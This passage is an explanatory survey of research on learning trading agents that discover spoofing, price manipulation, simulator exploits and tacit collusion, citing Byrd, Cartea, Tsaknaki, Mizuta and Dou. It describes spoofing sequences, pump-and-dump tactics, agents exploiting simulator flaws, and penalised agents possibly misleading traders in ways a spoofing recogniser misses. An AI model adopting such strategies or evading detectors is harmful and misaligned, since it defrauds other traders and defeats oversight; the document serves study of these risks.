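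The model also assumes that the tilt outlasts the order that caused it. The large order has expired by the time the maker tries to sell, but the model assumes that other traders have added their own buy orders by then. In the main version, the large order always draws in these buy orders. An extension shows that for most of the companies it needs to succeed only 50% to 80% of the time, depending on the stock and the time step. For Cisco and Intel the required rate is 80% to 96%, so the Cisco example above is less robust than it looks.

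In the doctoral thesis *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, García Arenas (2025) builds this uncertainty into the main model. Manipulation still appears, and it persists under several other changes, including a limited trading day, a trend in the asset's value, orders at several prices, and orders that trade more than one unit.

*Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2024) also narrows the original claim. In one of the original examples, based on Amazon data, the sequence was optimal only when the maker would have welcomed a trade against its large order. It would have bought at the bid and then quickly sold at the ask into the buying its order had prompted. The paper calls this manipulation for a round-trip trade, and reserves "spoofing" for cases where the maker prefers the large order not to trade.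 The original result therefore covers more tactics than spoofing in the usual sense, which matters for legal tests of intent.

Cartea and colleagues simulated two learning market makers that traded Cisco once a second, each starting with four units. After training separately, they spoofed about 15 and 13 times in 50 steps, and their large orders occasionally cancelled each other out. After more training together, the first stopped spoofing and used the tilt in the order book that the second created.

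### Byrd's simulated market

The theorem describes the outcome of successful learning, and *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) showed a learner reaching it in a market run on ABIDES, an open-source simulator of an exchange and its traders. The market had 1,010 other traders. Of these, 500 placed fairly random orders around a private valuation, another 500 bought or sold when the price differed from their own valuation, and ten were fast traders who used the order book to predict short-term price moves.

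Byrd first wrote a spoofer by hand. It bought shares, placed buy orders just below the best bid, kept moving those orders so they stayed close to the market without trading, and sold the shares once others had bid up the price. Then it cancelled the buy orders. Over hundreds of simulated days, the ten book-watching traders lost money to it. The other thousand traders did slightly better than before, presumably because the book-watchers had been exploiting them.

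Byrd also used examples from the hand-written spoofer to train and test a recogniser, a neural network that scores a sequence of 20 orders and cancellations between 0 and 1 by how much it resembles spoofing. The data contained about 2.6 million sequences, 3.2% of them from the spoofer. On the test sequences, the recogniser raised 36 false alarms and missed one case of spoofing. The only information it needed about each message was whether it was an order or a cancellation, and whether it concerned buying or selling.

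That accuracy probably has more to do with the simulation than with spoofing. A similar network did almost as well when it knew only which messages were cancellations. The simulated honest traders must therefore have cancelled orders in very distinctive patterns, whereas market makers on a real exchange cancel orders all day for legitimate reasons.

Byrd then replaced the spoofer with a Q-learning agent that had six actions: buy immediately, place a buy order slightly below the market, sell everything, cancel open orders, renew the buy order, or do nothing. The reward was the profit from each completed trade, minus a small charge for every message. Byrd trained the agent for ten simulated days and tested it on ten more.

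| Trader | Average profit per day | Book-watchers' average result | Recogniser's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest rules | $517 | −$1,654 | 0.000 |
| Learner unable to place waiting orders or cancel | $405 | −$1,776 | 0.000 |
| Hand-written spoofing rules | $48,627 | −$158,853 | 0.842 |
| Unrestricted learner | $61,764 | −$756,587 | 0.755 |
| Learner with reduced reward for spoofing | $19,987 | −$86,130 | 0.072 |
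| Learner steered away from spoofing actions | $21,871 | −$83,964 | 0.043 |

The unrestricted learner's profit depended on the size of its waiting orders. The table gives the result for 2,500 shares. With 1,500 shares, the learner made about $121,000 a day, and with 750, about $24,000. It also had rare but enormous losses, which Byrd attributes to waiting orders that traded by accident.

Nobody told this agent to spoof, and none of its six actions was a complete spoofing sequence. But Byrd had already used the hand-written rules to check that those actions were enough to spoof this market and that spoofing paid far better than honest trading. Under those favourable conditions, rewarding profit was enough to lead a simple learner to the sequence. The experiment doesn't show how often a learner would find it in a market where spoofing is less lucrative or the list of actions is much longer.

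### Penalising what the recogniser detects

Byrd tried two ways of discouraging the behavior. One reduced the reward for a profitable trade in proportion to the recogniser's score, so a $1,000 profit with a score of 0.9 counted as only $100. The other applied the score before the agent acted, making an action less likely if adding it to the agent's recent messages would make them look like spoofing.

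Both cut the average score by at least 90% and eliminated the enormous losses. Profit fell by about two-thirds but was still roughly 40 times what the honest rules earned. Byrd concludes that the agents had learned to make respectable profits without spoofing.

The results cast doubt on this, because the book-watching traders still lost about 50 times as much to the penalised agents as to the honest trader. The agents may have discovered a better legitimate strategy, or they may have kept misleading the book-watchers in ways the recogniser scored as harmless. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because Byrd defines spoofing as a high score from the recogniser. Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit only behaviour that the recogniser can identify. In related simulations, a manipulator trained against a detector became harder to recognise but less effective.

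More recent research has looked for other tricks a learner might find. In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026), a single trained agent learns to profit from simulated retail traders who follow the herd. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) considers an agent that manipulates prices through the impact of its real trades.

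### Would other traders keep reacting?

A learned spoofer needs other traders to treat its orders as genuine. The ten book-watchers in Byrd's market follow fixed rules, so they lose an average of about $757,000 a day to the unrestricted learner and keep trading the same way. A real firm would quickly switch off a program losing that much, perhaps on the first day, so the simulated profits are a poor guide to what spoofing could earn in practice.

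The model by Cartea and colleagues uses reactions measured on a real exchange but holds them fixed. In one simulation with Cisco data and half-second steps, two separately trained makers each completed about 41 spoofing sequences in 50 steps. If large orders were false that often, the imbalance would be a poor guide to real demand, and other programs would presumably stop relying on it. García Arenas accepts that the probabilities may change as other traders adapt, and that they may or may not settle. The conditions for manipulation would then need checking again with the new probabilities.

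Spoofing can survive even when traders adapt to it, though. As more orders become false, fewer traders use the order book to predict prices, and spoofing earns less. Some spoofers then give up, which makes the book more informative and profitable to use again. The market could settle with some traders spoofing and others still reacting to the book.

Wang and Wellman tested this in a simulated market where ordinary traders could either ignore the order book or learn from it. When the hand-written spoofer was present, a smaller share of traders chose to learn from the book, but in most of the markets some still did, so the spoofer could still mislead them. García Arenas cites a theoretical model by Williams and Skrzypacz in which spoofing also persists after everyone has taken it into account.

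Evidence from human spoofers suggests the same. Cartea and colleagues report that Lee, Eom and Park, using Korea Exchange records that identified individual traders, found that spoofing brought substantial extra profits. Other traders were evidently still reacting to the spoofers' orders, but there may have been few enough spoofers for the order book to remain a useful guide. That might not be true if many firms trained similar agents on the same data.

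The way people spoof may also help to keep the signal believable. According to *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025), earlier research found that spoofers placed their orders deep in the book, well away from the best price. The learner in the Nasdaq model never places orders there. The paper itself estimates how the size and position of a new order affect the next price move on cryptocurrency exchanges. Repeating these estimates as spoofing becomes more or less common would show directly whether other traders had stopped reacting.

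## Learned price manipulation and flaws in simulated markets

A spoofer profits from orders that never trade, but a trader can also manipulate a price with real trades. In some models of a market, a trader who starts with no shares and knows nothing about the company can make money on average by buying shares and then selling them all. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (July 2026), Ioanna-Yvonni Tsaknaki, Andrea Macrì and Fabrizio Lillo tested whether a learned agent would find this profit. The agent found it, but it is doubtful that the profit exists outside the model.

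### How a round trip can make money

A round trip is a series of trades that starts and ends with the trader holding no shares. It normally loses money, because buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down. If a round trip has a positive expected profit that comes only from its own price impact, economists call it dynamic arbitrage or price manipulation. Here, "price manipulation" is a mathematical term that applies whether or not the trades are legal.

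In the model, the agent trades a volume *v* at each step, positive for a purchase and negative for a sale. The trade has two effects. It moves the market price permanently by

f(v) = θ × |v|^δ,

upwards for a purchase and downwards for a sale. It also has a temporary cost. A buyer pays κ × v per unit more than the market price before the trade, and a seller receives less by the same rule. The price moves randomly as well, but these movements average zero. If *q* is the agent's holding after each trade, the expected cash at the end is

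E = sum of (f(v) × q) − κ × sum of v².

The first sum multiplies each price move by the holding whose value it changes. The second is the cost of trading in large amounts.

The exponent δ determines whether the agent can profit. If δ is 1, a sale of six units lowers the price exactly as much as six one-unit purchases raise it. If δ is 0.1, a sale of six units moves the price only 6^0.1, or about 1.2, times as much as a one-unit trade, so six one-unit purchases raise the price about five times as much as the sale lowers it.

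Tsaknaki and colleagues use 21 steps, with δ = 0.1, θ = 0.0001 and κ = 0.0003. An agent limited to one buying speed and one selling speed does best by buying about 0.184 units at each of the first 18 steps and selling about 1.101 units at each of the last three. The table gives prices in ten-thousandths, relative to the starting price.

| | 18 purchases | 3 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Price move per trade | +0.84 | −1.01 |
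| Total price move | +15.2 | −3.0 |
| Average market price just before a trade | +7.2 | +14.2 |
| Average price paid or received, after the temporary cost | +7.7 | +10.9 |

The agent gains a little over 0.0003 per unit on 3.3 units, or about 0.001 in total. It sells quickly, even though that raises the temporary cost, because three large sales reverse little of the price rise from 18 small purchases.

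The profit is sensitive to δ. With δ = 1 and everything else unchanged, the same trades would lose about 0.001. With δ = 0.5, the best plan of this kind would earn only about 0.00006.

### The learner against the estimator

Tsaknaki and colleagues compared two ways of finding such a plan in limited data. In one, the trader knows the form of the model but has to estimate δ, θ and κ from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders that each buy at a steady pace. It then calculates the best plan for those estimates.

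The other is a reinforcement learning agent that is given no information about the model. It observes the time step, its holding and the market price, and can trade up to 15 units at each step. One neural network outputs a trade and another estimates the reward that will follow. The agent trained for 500 sessions and had to close its position at the last step of each.

The researchers tested each plan on 1,000 new sessions. For the estimating traders they repeated the whole procedure 100 times, because the results depended heavily on which orders the trader happened to observe. Average profits per session, again in ten-thousandths, were as follows:

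| Trader | Low volatility (0.002) | Intermediate (0.003) | High (0.0168) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best two-speed plan, true parameters | 13 | 14 | 32 |
| Numerical search over all plans, true parameters | 23 | 25 | 48 |
| Parameters estimated from 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Parameters estimated from 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| Learner, 500 sessions | 5 | 5 | 11 |

At intermediate volatility, the learner's profit was small but statistically significant (p = 0.01). The trader with 500 orders lost heavily, and the trader with 5,000 roughly broke even. The paper describes the 5,000-order trader as significantly profitable, but its result differed from zero in only 5% of the repetitions, which is what chance would produce. At low volatility, 5,000 orders were enough to beat the learner. At high volatility, no method made a statistically significant profit.

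The estimator probably lost money by relying too heavily on its cost estimates. When it underestimates the temporary cost, it trades in large amounts, and the true cost rises with the square of the amount. The learner traded cautiously. At intermediate volatility, its profit varied between sessions less than a third as much as the two-speed plan's, so its average profit could be lower but more statistically significant.

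It is less clear what the agent learned. It bought during the first 20 steps and sold everything at the last, when the rules required it to. The reward formula in the main experiment has the wrong sign for cash, so it credits the agent for buying. When the researchers reversed the sign so that selling earned reward, the agent sold first and bought back at the end. This is just as profitable in the model, because purchases and sales have symmetrical effects. In both versions, the agent took the side that its reward favoured at each step, and the forced last trade completed the manipulation. Its main achievement was to trade in small amounts. By the paper's formula, buying steadily for 20 steps and selling at the last is profitable only if each purchase is below about 0.14 units, less than a hundredth of the permitted maximum.

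The high-volatility setting is also the realistic one. Tsaknaki and colleagues derived its volatility from that of Microsoft's shares in 2018 and the typical duration of a large order, and used published figures for real orders to set matching impact parameters. Volatility in the other two settings is 5.6 and 8.4 times lower. In the realistic setting, even a trader who knew the two-speed plan would need about 80,000 round trips before the expected profit was two standard errors above zero. If each trip lasted 0.39 of a trading day, as a typical large order does, they would take more than a century.

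Learning in a live market would be expensive too. One trade of 15 units has a temporary cost of 0.0675, as much as the learner's finished plan would earn in 135 sessions. The experiment shows only that an agent can learn manipulation cheaply in a quiet simulated market that permits it, not that one would learn it on an exchange.

### Making other traders push the price

In this model, a formula takes the other side of every trade. In earlier experiments the learner profited from simulated traders, so it was easier to see who lost money.

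Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, used a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly keeps the best candidates and makes new ones by mixing and randomly altering them. Each candidate was a fixed list of 800 actions, and each action was to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. The algorithm tested 10,000 lists in each of 1,500 rounds, or 15 million simulated sessions. Mizuta built no strategy into the lists and scored them only by profit.

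The market contained 900 other traders, who formed expectations from the share's true value, recent price trends and random noise. Mizuta allowed the trends a much heavier weight than the other two. The winning list began with heavy buying, which raised the price. The trend-followers kept it rising after the program had mostly stopped buying, and the program then sold to them at the higher price. People have long used this scheme, known as "pump and dump".

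Mizuta then repeated the search in a market where the program's trades didn't affect prices. Backtests work the same way, because they run a strategy on recorded prices. The best list now mostly bought shares below their true value and didn't manipulate the market. Mizuta concludes that a program trained only on backtests will not discover manipulation. The reasoning is sound for the training period, but a program that keeps learning in a live market could still discover manipulation there.

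Every candidate in the experiment faced the same random events, so the winning list fits one session and can't react to another. Mizuta ran the full search once and did not test the result on new data, arguing that one success is enough to show that a program can discover the tactic. That is fair, but the experiment doesn't show how easily a program would find it in a less trend-driven market.

*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) studies a trader with a reason to accept losses on its trades. A benchmark is a published value that determines payments on other contracts. Suppose a trader owns contracts that pay $100,000 for every dollar the benchmark rises, and the benchmark is an average of trade prices. If the trader loses $5,000 on purchases that raise the average by ten cents, the contracts pay $10,000, for a net gain of $5,000.

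The simulated market had one trader that also held contracts tied to the benchmark, and many others with no stake in it. The manipulator used either simple rules or a strategy learned through deep reinforcement learning. It did worse on its trades but much better on its outside holdings. The main victims were therefore people on the opposite side of the benchmark contracts, who might not trade in that market at all. The learning agent's reward included its benchmark holdings, so the incentive to manipulate was built in and the agent only had to discover the trades.

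A learner can also profit from price movements it didn't start, such as those caused by another program's trading schedule. Jafree, Jain and Firoozye (2025), in *When AI Trading Agents Compete*, trained a market maker alongside a program that split a large order into equal slices. They told the learner whether the other program was buying, selling or absent. It learned to profit from the price drift that the slices caused, though the other program's costs did not necessarily rise much. However, its strategy was only partly sound. Its median holding was zero when the other program was absent and six units while that program was buying. While the program was selling, the median was four units, although a trader expecting the price to fall would want to hold fewer shares than usual.

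### A flaw in the market or in the model?

Trend-followers, benchmark counterparties and programs that trade on a schedule all exist in real markets. Unlike them, the formula that loses money to Tsaknaki's learner never runs out of money and never detects the repeated pattern of small purchases before large sales.

In *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (2004), Huberman and Stanzl asked which price impact formulas a working market could have. They considered a trader who has no view on future prices but knows well how trades move them. If permanent impact follows the same rule at all times, it has to be proportional to volume. Any other rule lets the trader build a series of round trips whose expected profit grows without limit, even relative to its risk, which they call quasi-arbitrage. A trader who could do this would want to trade ever larger amounts, so the market couldn't settle.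 The temporary part of the impact can take a more general form.

Some empirical studies had nevertheless estimated that permanent price impact was not proportional to volume. Huberman and Stanzl suggest that either people can manipulate those markets or the estimates depend on a false assumption, for example that impact follows the same rule at all times or that the whole immediate price reaction is permanent.

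The second interpretation seems more likely for a profit as simple as the one in Tsaknaki's model, because price impact in real markets fades. Jafree and colleagues checked their simulator against this pattern. The price moved with the square root of the quantity traded so far while the large order was trading, then slowly reversed part of that move at a rate close to the one measured in real data. In Tsaknaki's model, the first of 18 purchases still supports the price in full when the agent sells. If its effect faded before then, the slow buyer would lose some of the advantage.

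Manipulation can remain possible even when price impact fades. Jim Gatheral extended the theory to continuous trading in 2010. In that setting, a square-root rule for immediate impact still permits manipulation if the impact decays exponentially. For example, if impact decays at a rate of one per trading period, a trader who buys slowly for ten-elevenths of the period and then sells ten times as fast for the rest makes a profit before other costs.

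Researchers still use simulators that combine exponential decay with square-root scaling. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026) trains agents to carry out large orders in one fitted to data on more than 400 American shares. One agent's average cost, relative to the price when the order arrived, was 2.13 basis points, compared with 5.23 for a standard schedule that follows trading volume. The flaw may do no harm when an agent can only buy until its order is complete, because it can't make a round trip. The same simulator would be a poor choice for an agent that can both buy and sell, unless the simulator's other costs exceed the free profit from a round trip.

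The theorists' test can also miss real opportunities. *Optimal attacks* considers markets where a price movement forces some participants to trade, for example because a lender demands more collateral. Such a market can satisfy Huberman and Stanzl's condition and still offer profitable round trips, because a trader can push the price to the level that triggers the forced trades and then trade against them. In the Singapore case, forced trades happened at absurd prices, although nobody had pushed the price on purpose.

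A free profit in a simulator is not proof of a bug. The profit is more credible if we can identify who would lose the money in a real market and why they would keep losing it. A rule that forces a borrower to sell is a plausible reason, but a price-impact formula that a researcher fitted to averages doesn't explain why anyone would keep losing.

### Other faults a learner can exploit

The trading firm Hudson River Trading describes building a simulator from historical market data so that an agent could learn from simulated trading days.

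*Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) explains a limit of historical market data. A recorded order book shows which waiting orders a purchase would have used up, so a simulator can reproduce that direct impact. But the record can't show how other traders would have responded, because the purchase never happened. Many agents therefore train with direct impact only, or with none. As Mizuta found, this prevents agents from learning manipulation, but it also makes large trades look cheaper than they are.

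A simulator that fills orders too easily can make a losing strategy look profitable. Suppose an agent keeps an order to buy 100 shares at the back of the queue at $10.00, with the ask at $10.01. On 80 of 100 occasions, somebody sells a few shares at $10.00 and the price holds, so a buyer could resell at the ask for a gain of $1. On the other 20, sellers use up the whole queue and the price falls, so a buyer loses $2. A simulator that fills the agent's order whenever anyone sells at $10.00 would show a profit of $40. On an exchange with price-time priority, the agent would have bought only on the 20 occasions when the price fell, and lost $40.

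Future information can also leak into the training data. Suppose a programmer divides each day's price by the highest price of the year. The scaled price is then exactly 1 on the day of the peak, and an agent soon learns to sell at 1. Nobody trading that day could have known the price had peaked. *Agentic Trading* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning results are highly sensitive to such choices. It recommends that papers separate training and test data by date and state their assumptions about costs, delays and fills.

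*An Impulse Control Approach to Market Making in a Hawkes LOB Market* (2025) adds a transaction fee to its simulator, partly as a precaution against the learner making artificial profits through round trips that cost nothing. The fee isn't evidence that an agent had done so.

Jafree and colleagues used the same kind of simulator with a fee of one basis point, and their market maker's results still look too good. Before the additional training, its average Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) was about 129 over ten five-minute sessions. If this figure is annual, like others in the paper, the average daily profit would be about eight times its typical daily variation, and the agent would practically never lose money on a given day. The ratio fell below −90 when a scheduled program joined the market and traded almost twice as much as all other traders combined. The agent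 had evidently learned to trade in one particular artificial market, though these results don't identify a specific fault that it exploited.

*TradeGauntlet* (2026) seems to contain the clearest admission that a learner exploited an artefact. It tests compliance controls for trading agents in a simulator with one account and one asset. Every trading schedule in its main family executes with a market order, which trades immediately at the best available price. The learned baseline, apparently a detector that judges trades, exploits this regularity and might do much worse against a manipulator who used orders that wait to be filled. Byrd's spoofing recogniser probably benefited from a similar regularity in how the simulated traders cancelled orders.

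Researchers have collected many cases of agents exploiting simulator faults in games and robotics, but well-documented cases in trading are surprisingly hard to find. The faults may be rarer in trading simulators, but under-reporting is at least as likely an explanation. A researcher who sees an impossible profit will usually fix the simulator and publish only the later result, and a trading firm has little reason to publish the fault or the result. If the fault is less obvious, researchers may mistake the exploit for a good strategy.

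### Luck that looks like skill

A strategy can also look profitable by chance, even when neither the market nor the simulator has a flaw. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 strategies on a year of data, and each has a true average profit of zero. About 23 of them will have a measured average more than two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. On average, the best of the 1,000 will be about 3.2 standard errors above zero.

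The table shows how the best result improves as the researcher tries more strategies. It assumes that the strategies' results are independent, each strategy's daily profit typically varies by $10,000, and the year has 250 trading days.

| Skill-less strategies tried | Typical score of the best, in standard errors | Its apparent profit for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | $240,000 |
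| 100 | 2.5 | $400,000 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | $510,000 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | $610,000 |

All the winners have an expected profit of zero the following year. This is backtest overfitting, in which a strategy fits accidents of the past data. Similar strategies tend to be lucky together, so 1,000 variations on one idea would produce a somewhat less impressive winner than 1,000 unrelated strategies. A published result may mention only the winner, and readers can't correct for the search unless they know how many strategies the researcher tried.

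Training a learned agent is also a search through strategies, often a very large one. Hudson River Trading describes financial rewards as very noisy, so an agent can easily reinforce an action that was merely lucky. Researchers usually guard against this by testing the agent on data they didn't use to train it or to choose between versions of it. If they keep adjusting the agent until it passes, the test data become part of the search.

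Testing an agent on new data can show whether its profits were luck, but not whether they depend on a fault in the simulator. Tsaknaki and colleagues tested their learner on 1,000 new sessions, which is good protection against overfitting, but every session used the same impact formula. An agent that relies on a fault in the simulator will pass such a test every time. To find the fault, researchers have to change the simulator, for example by making impact fade or putting the agent's orders at the back of a realistic queue, and then check whether the agent still profits.

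## Learned coordination between trading programs

When two learned agents trade in the same market, each is part of the other's environment. If both trade slightly less than they would under competition, both earn more, and they may learn to do this without communicating. Economists call such profits supra-competitive. In the best-known example, Calvano and colleagues (2020) showed that simple pricing programs for simulated shops learned to keep prices high and to punish a rival that cut them. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, asked whether traders' programs could do the same in a market where random orders obscure what each one is doing. In simulations, they found two ways this can happen, one of which depends on the programs learning badly.

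### The gain from holding back

The simulated market has two informed speculators, who know exactly what an asset will pay at the end of the period. Noise traders send random orders. Information-insensitive investors ignore news, buying when the price is below its long-run average and selling when it is above. A market maker sees the combined order of the speculators and noise traders, and sets a price that limits its holdings and its pricing errors. The asset then pays out, and a new one replaces it.

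Suppose the asset is usually worth $100 but will pay $112 today, and each unit ordered raises the price by one cent. Leaving out the noise traders, the speculators' choices look like this:

| Units bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 400 each | $108 | $1,600 each |
| 350 each | $107 | $1,750 each |
| 300 each | $106 | $1,800 each |
| 400 by one, 300 by the other | $107 | $2,000 and $1,500 |

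Under competition each buys 400, because neither can then do better by changing its own order. A cartel would have them buy 300 each, but either could make an extra $200 by secretly buying 400.

Dou and colleagues measure coordination by how much of the distance between competition and a cartel the speculators cover:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit).

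Buying 350 each gives a Δ of 150/200, or 0.75. Despite the high Δ, profits rise by only about 9%, because even a full cartel of two would earn just 12.5% more than two traders who compete.

The speculators are Q-learning programs that keep a table of values, as in the spoofing example. Each takes as input the last period's price and asset value and the current asset value, and chooses among 15 order sizes, so its table has 46,500 entries. It has no information about its rival and learns only from its own profits.

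### Price-trigger strategies

In a price-trigger strategy, traders hold back as long as the price moves moderately, and punish a larger move by trading aggressively for a while. They rely on the price because they can't see each other's orders. If the punishment were certain, a speculator who bought 400 units would gain $200 now and lose $200 in each period of punishment. With the study's discount factor of 0.95, one period of punishment would cost $190 in present value, slightly too little to deter the purchase. Two periods would cost about $370, which would be enough.

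The programs can't reason about deterrence. In terms of the example, they arrive at the strategy roughly as follows:

1. Early in training, both order at random. Against a rival that buys 350 units on average, buying 400 earns $1,800 and buying 300 earns $1,650, so both tables favor large orders.
2. As random exploration fades, both buy 400 and earn only $1,600. The values of large orders fall, while the values of the small orders, which the programs now rarely try, hardly change.
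3. Eventually, the small order has the higher value in states that follow a moderate price move. Both programs switch to it and earn $1,800. Their small orders keep the next price move moderate, so the same state returns and the value rises further.
4. After a strong price move, the large order keeps the higher value, since a program that cut back alone would earn only $1,500.

The last step supplies the punishment, although neither table contains anything that represents a rival or an offense.

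Dou and colleagues tested the trained programs by adding an unexpected noise order that moved the price against them. When the order was about 0.25% of a program's average order, the programs didn't react. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, they traded more aggressively in the next period, by a similar amount in each case, and somewhat more aggressively in the period after that. The researchers also forced one program to trade aggressively for a single period. It gained at its rival's expense, but then both programs traded aggressively and lost money. The program that had deviated took part in the punishment because it was responding to the same price as its rival.

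In this setting, Δ averaged about 0.75 over 1,000 training sessions. It fell to zero when the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' inputs, which is good evidence that the coordination depended on that price.

### Bad luck that is never corrected

Price-trigger strategies work only if the speculators' trades can be inferred from the price, so they arise only when there is little noise trading and there are many information-insensitive investors. Heavy noise trading obscures the speculators' orders. When there are few information-insensitive investors, the market maker focuses on estimating the asset's true value, and the speculators have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing it. Noise then dominates the price even when there is little noise trading.

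Profits remained above the competitive level in these markets too. Two of the researchers said in a Wharton interview, *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, that this surprised them. They attribute it to what they call over-pruning, a learning bias that leads the programs to rule out aggressive trades too soon.

Suppose noise traders in the example randomly buy or sell 500 units, which moves the price up or down by $5. If both speculators buy 400 units, each either loses $400 or makes $3,600. If both buy 300, each makes either $300 or $3,300, so luck affects the smaller order less.

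When large orders do badly by chance, a program lowers its estimate of their value and stops choosing them, so it doesn't get the results that would correct the estimate. An overestimate gets corrected because the program keeps placing large orders and updates on the results. Only the underestimates of aggressive trading therefore persist. Occasional random exploration should correct them, but its results are also noisy, and it becomes rarer as training goes on.

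The learning rate, which Dou and colleagues call the forgetting rate, determines how serious the problem is. At their main setting of 0.01, each estimated value is effectively an average over about 200 recent attempts. In the example, that leaves a typical error of about $140 in the estimated value of the large order. Against a rival who buys 400, the large order's true value is only $100 more than the small one's, so chance can easily make the small order look better.

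When the researchers forced one speculator to trade aggressively in a noisy market, it made more money and its rival lost some, as before. But in the next period both went back to their usual orders. Each program avoided the more profitable trade because it had wrongly learned that the trade was a bad one, not because anything was deterring it.

Dou and colleagues also varied the forgetting rate in the noisy market. Δ was about 0.8 for each program when both used a rate of 0.1, and about 0.2 when both used 0.001, which makes learning slower but more accurate. When one program used each rate, the slower learner had a Δ of 1.2, meaning it earned more than its share of a cartel's profit, and the faster learner had a Δ of 0.1.

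The harm in this case comes from the programs' failure to find the best trade, and better learning removes most of it. Harmful conduct therefore doesn't require a clever search for exploits. A firm that inspected its program for a hidden scheme would find only a preference for modest orders. In quiet markets, however, giving the programs a longer memory strengthened their coordination, so making them more capable learners doesn't always reduce the harm.

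In both cases, the quirk in each program's environment is the other learner's behavior. In a quiet market, the other learner responds predictably to the last price. In a noisy market, it is too cautious, and a speculator loses most of its extra profit when a better learner replaces its rival. This fits the definition of an exploit, although neither program searched for a weakness.

Over-pruning also looks unstable, because a firm could raise its own profit by training its program more carefully. Dou and colleagues respond with an experiment in which the programs choose their own forgetting rates as well as their trades. The programs could all settle on high rates, which make them learn poorly. In practice, people choose these settings and compare their results with those of other firms, so the experiment is weak evidence that no firm would train its program more carefully.

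The columnist Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion." In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) asks, "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" Dou and colleagues define collusion by behavior, as trading in which profits exceed the competitive level and each trader could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. They accept that over-pruning might not count as collusion under the definition Calvano and colleagues use. Brown's objection is much stronger against over-pruning than against price-trigger strategies, in which each program's restraint does depend on how the other would respond. These definitions don't settle whether either could create legal liability.

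### The cost to the market

Speculators who hold back put less of what they know into the price. In the example, the price reaches $108 under competition but $107 when Δ is 0.75, so it falls $5 short of the true value instead of $4. Dou and colleagues plot the effects on market quality, and their formulas imply these approximate changes for a quiet market with many information-insensitive investors:

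| Compared with competition | Δ = 0.75 | Full cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Price informativeness | −23% | −44% |
| Liquidity | −30% | −50% |
| Average pricing error | +25% | +50% |

Price informativeness here is the variance of the speculators' orders divided by the variance of the noise traders' orders. Liquidity is the amount of noise trading needed to change the market maker's holdings by one unit, so the table doesn't imply that the spread would widen by 30%.

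Coordination has a smaller direct cost for other investors, adding only about a tenth to their losses. In the model's units, each speculator earns about 54 per period in the quiet market, and the information-insensitive investors lose about 108. Under competition they would still lose about 98, because they would still be trading against speculators who know the asset's value.

With much more noise, each speculator again earns about 54, but the information-insensitive investors lose 88 and the noise traders lose 20. The model's formulas imply that the noise traders would lose almost the same amount if the speculators competed. When there are few information-insensitive investors, noise traders bear the whole loss.

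### Planning a bubble

These speculators trade a new asset each period, so they can't buy something now to sell at a higher price later. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, studies a market where this is possible. That market also contains positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited means.

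In slides published by the European Central Bank, Goldstein (2026) contrasts the new programs with the "reactive Q-learning" of the first study. The new programs have an explicit planning module that predicts how an order placed now will change the situations they face later. With this module, two programs can learn to coordinate on a whole path of prices.

An invented example shows the opportunity. An asset is worth $100, and each unit traded moves its price by two cents.

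1. Two speculators buy 100 units each. The price rises to $104, and they pay $102 on average.
2. Trend followers see the rise and buy 300 units, which takes the price to $110.
3. The speculators sell their 200 units together at an average of $108, and each makes $600.
4. The price is back at $106 and may fall further when the trend followers notice that it has turned. They paid $107 on average for an asset worth $100.

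This resembles the pump-and-dump that Mizuta's search discovered, except that two programs have to cooperate. The paper identifies two obstacles to cooperation. Once a large bubble has formed, each speculator wants to sell first. In the example, the first to sell makes $700 and leaves the other $500. If no large bubble forms, one speculator has little means of punishing the other for deviating.

The trained programs overcame both obstacles with what the paper calls compounded price-trigger rules. When trend following was strong, they learned to create bubbles and then unwind their positions together, without communicating. They also learned to push the price too low and profit from its recovery. This made prices more volatile and caused crash-like reversals. The programs exploited a quirk of the trend followers, who treated any price rise as a reason to buy.

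An arbitrageur who knows the true value could stop this by selling early. In the example, selling 200 units after the first step would bring the price back to $100 before anyone saw a trend. An arbitrageur who can afford to sell only 50 would leave the price at $103, and the trend followers might still buy. The arbitrageur would then face a growing loss, and perhaps a lender's demand for more collateral, despite being right about the value. The danger is therefore greatest where trend followers have a lot of money and arbitrageurs have little.

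### Would it survive outside the model?

Training time is a serious obstacle. The sessions in the first study took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. If a new asset paid out every second of a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, the shortest session would take more than three years and the longest more than eight thousand. Asset values and noise orders came from fixed distributions throughout each session, but real markets change in much less time than this training would take.

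Dou and colleagues answer that firms train such programs in simulators, as hedge funds often do for programs that execute large orders. But their speculators learned by trading against each other, while real firms presumably train in private. A price-trigger strategy that a program learned against a copy of itself may not work against another firm's program with a different threshold. Over-pruning seems more likely to still occur with private training, because noise alone can lead a program to avoid large orders.

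The main experiments have two speculators. In the quiet market, Δ declines as the number grows from four to nine, but a lower Δ among more speculators can still mean a larger percentage gain in profit. A cartel of nine would earn almost 2.8 times what nine competitors earn, so a Δ of just 0.06 among nine speculators would raise their profits by a larger percentage than a Δ of 0.75 does between two.

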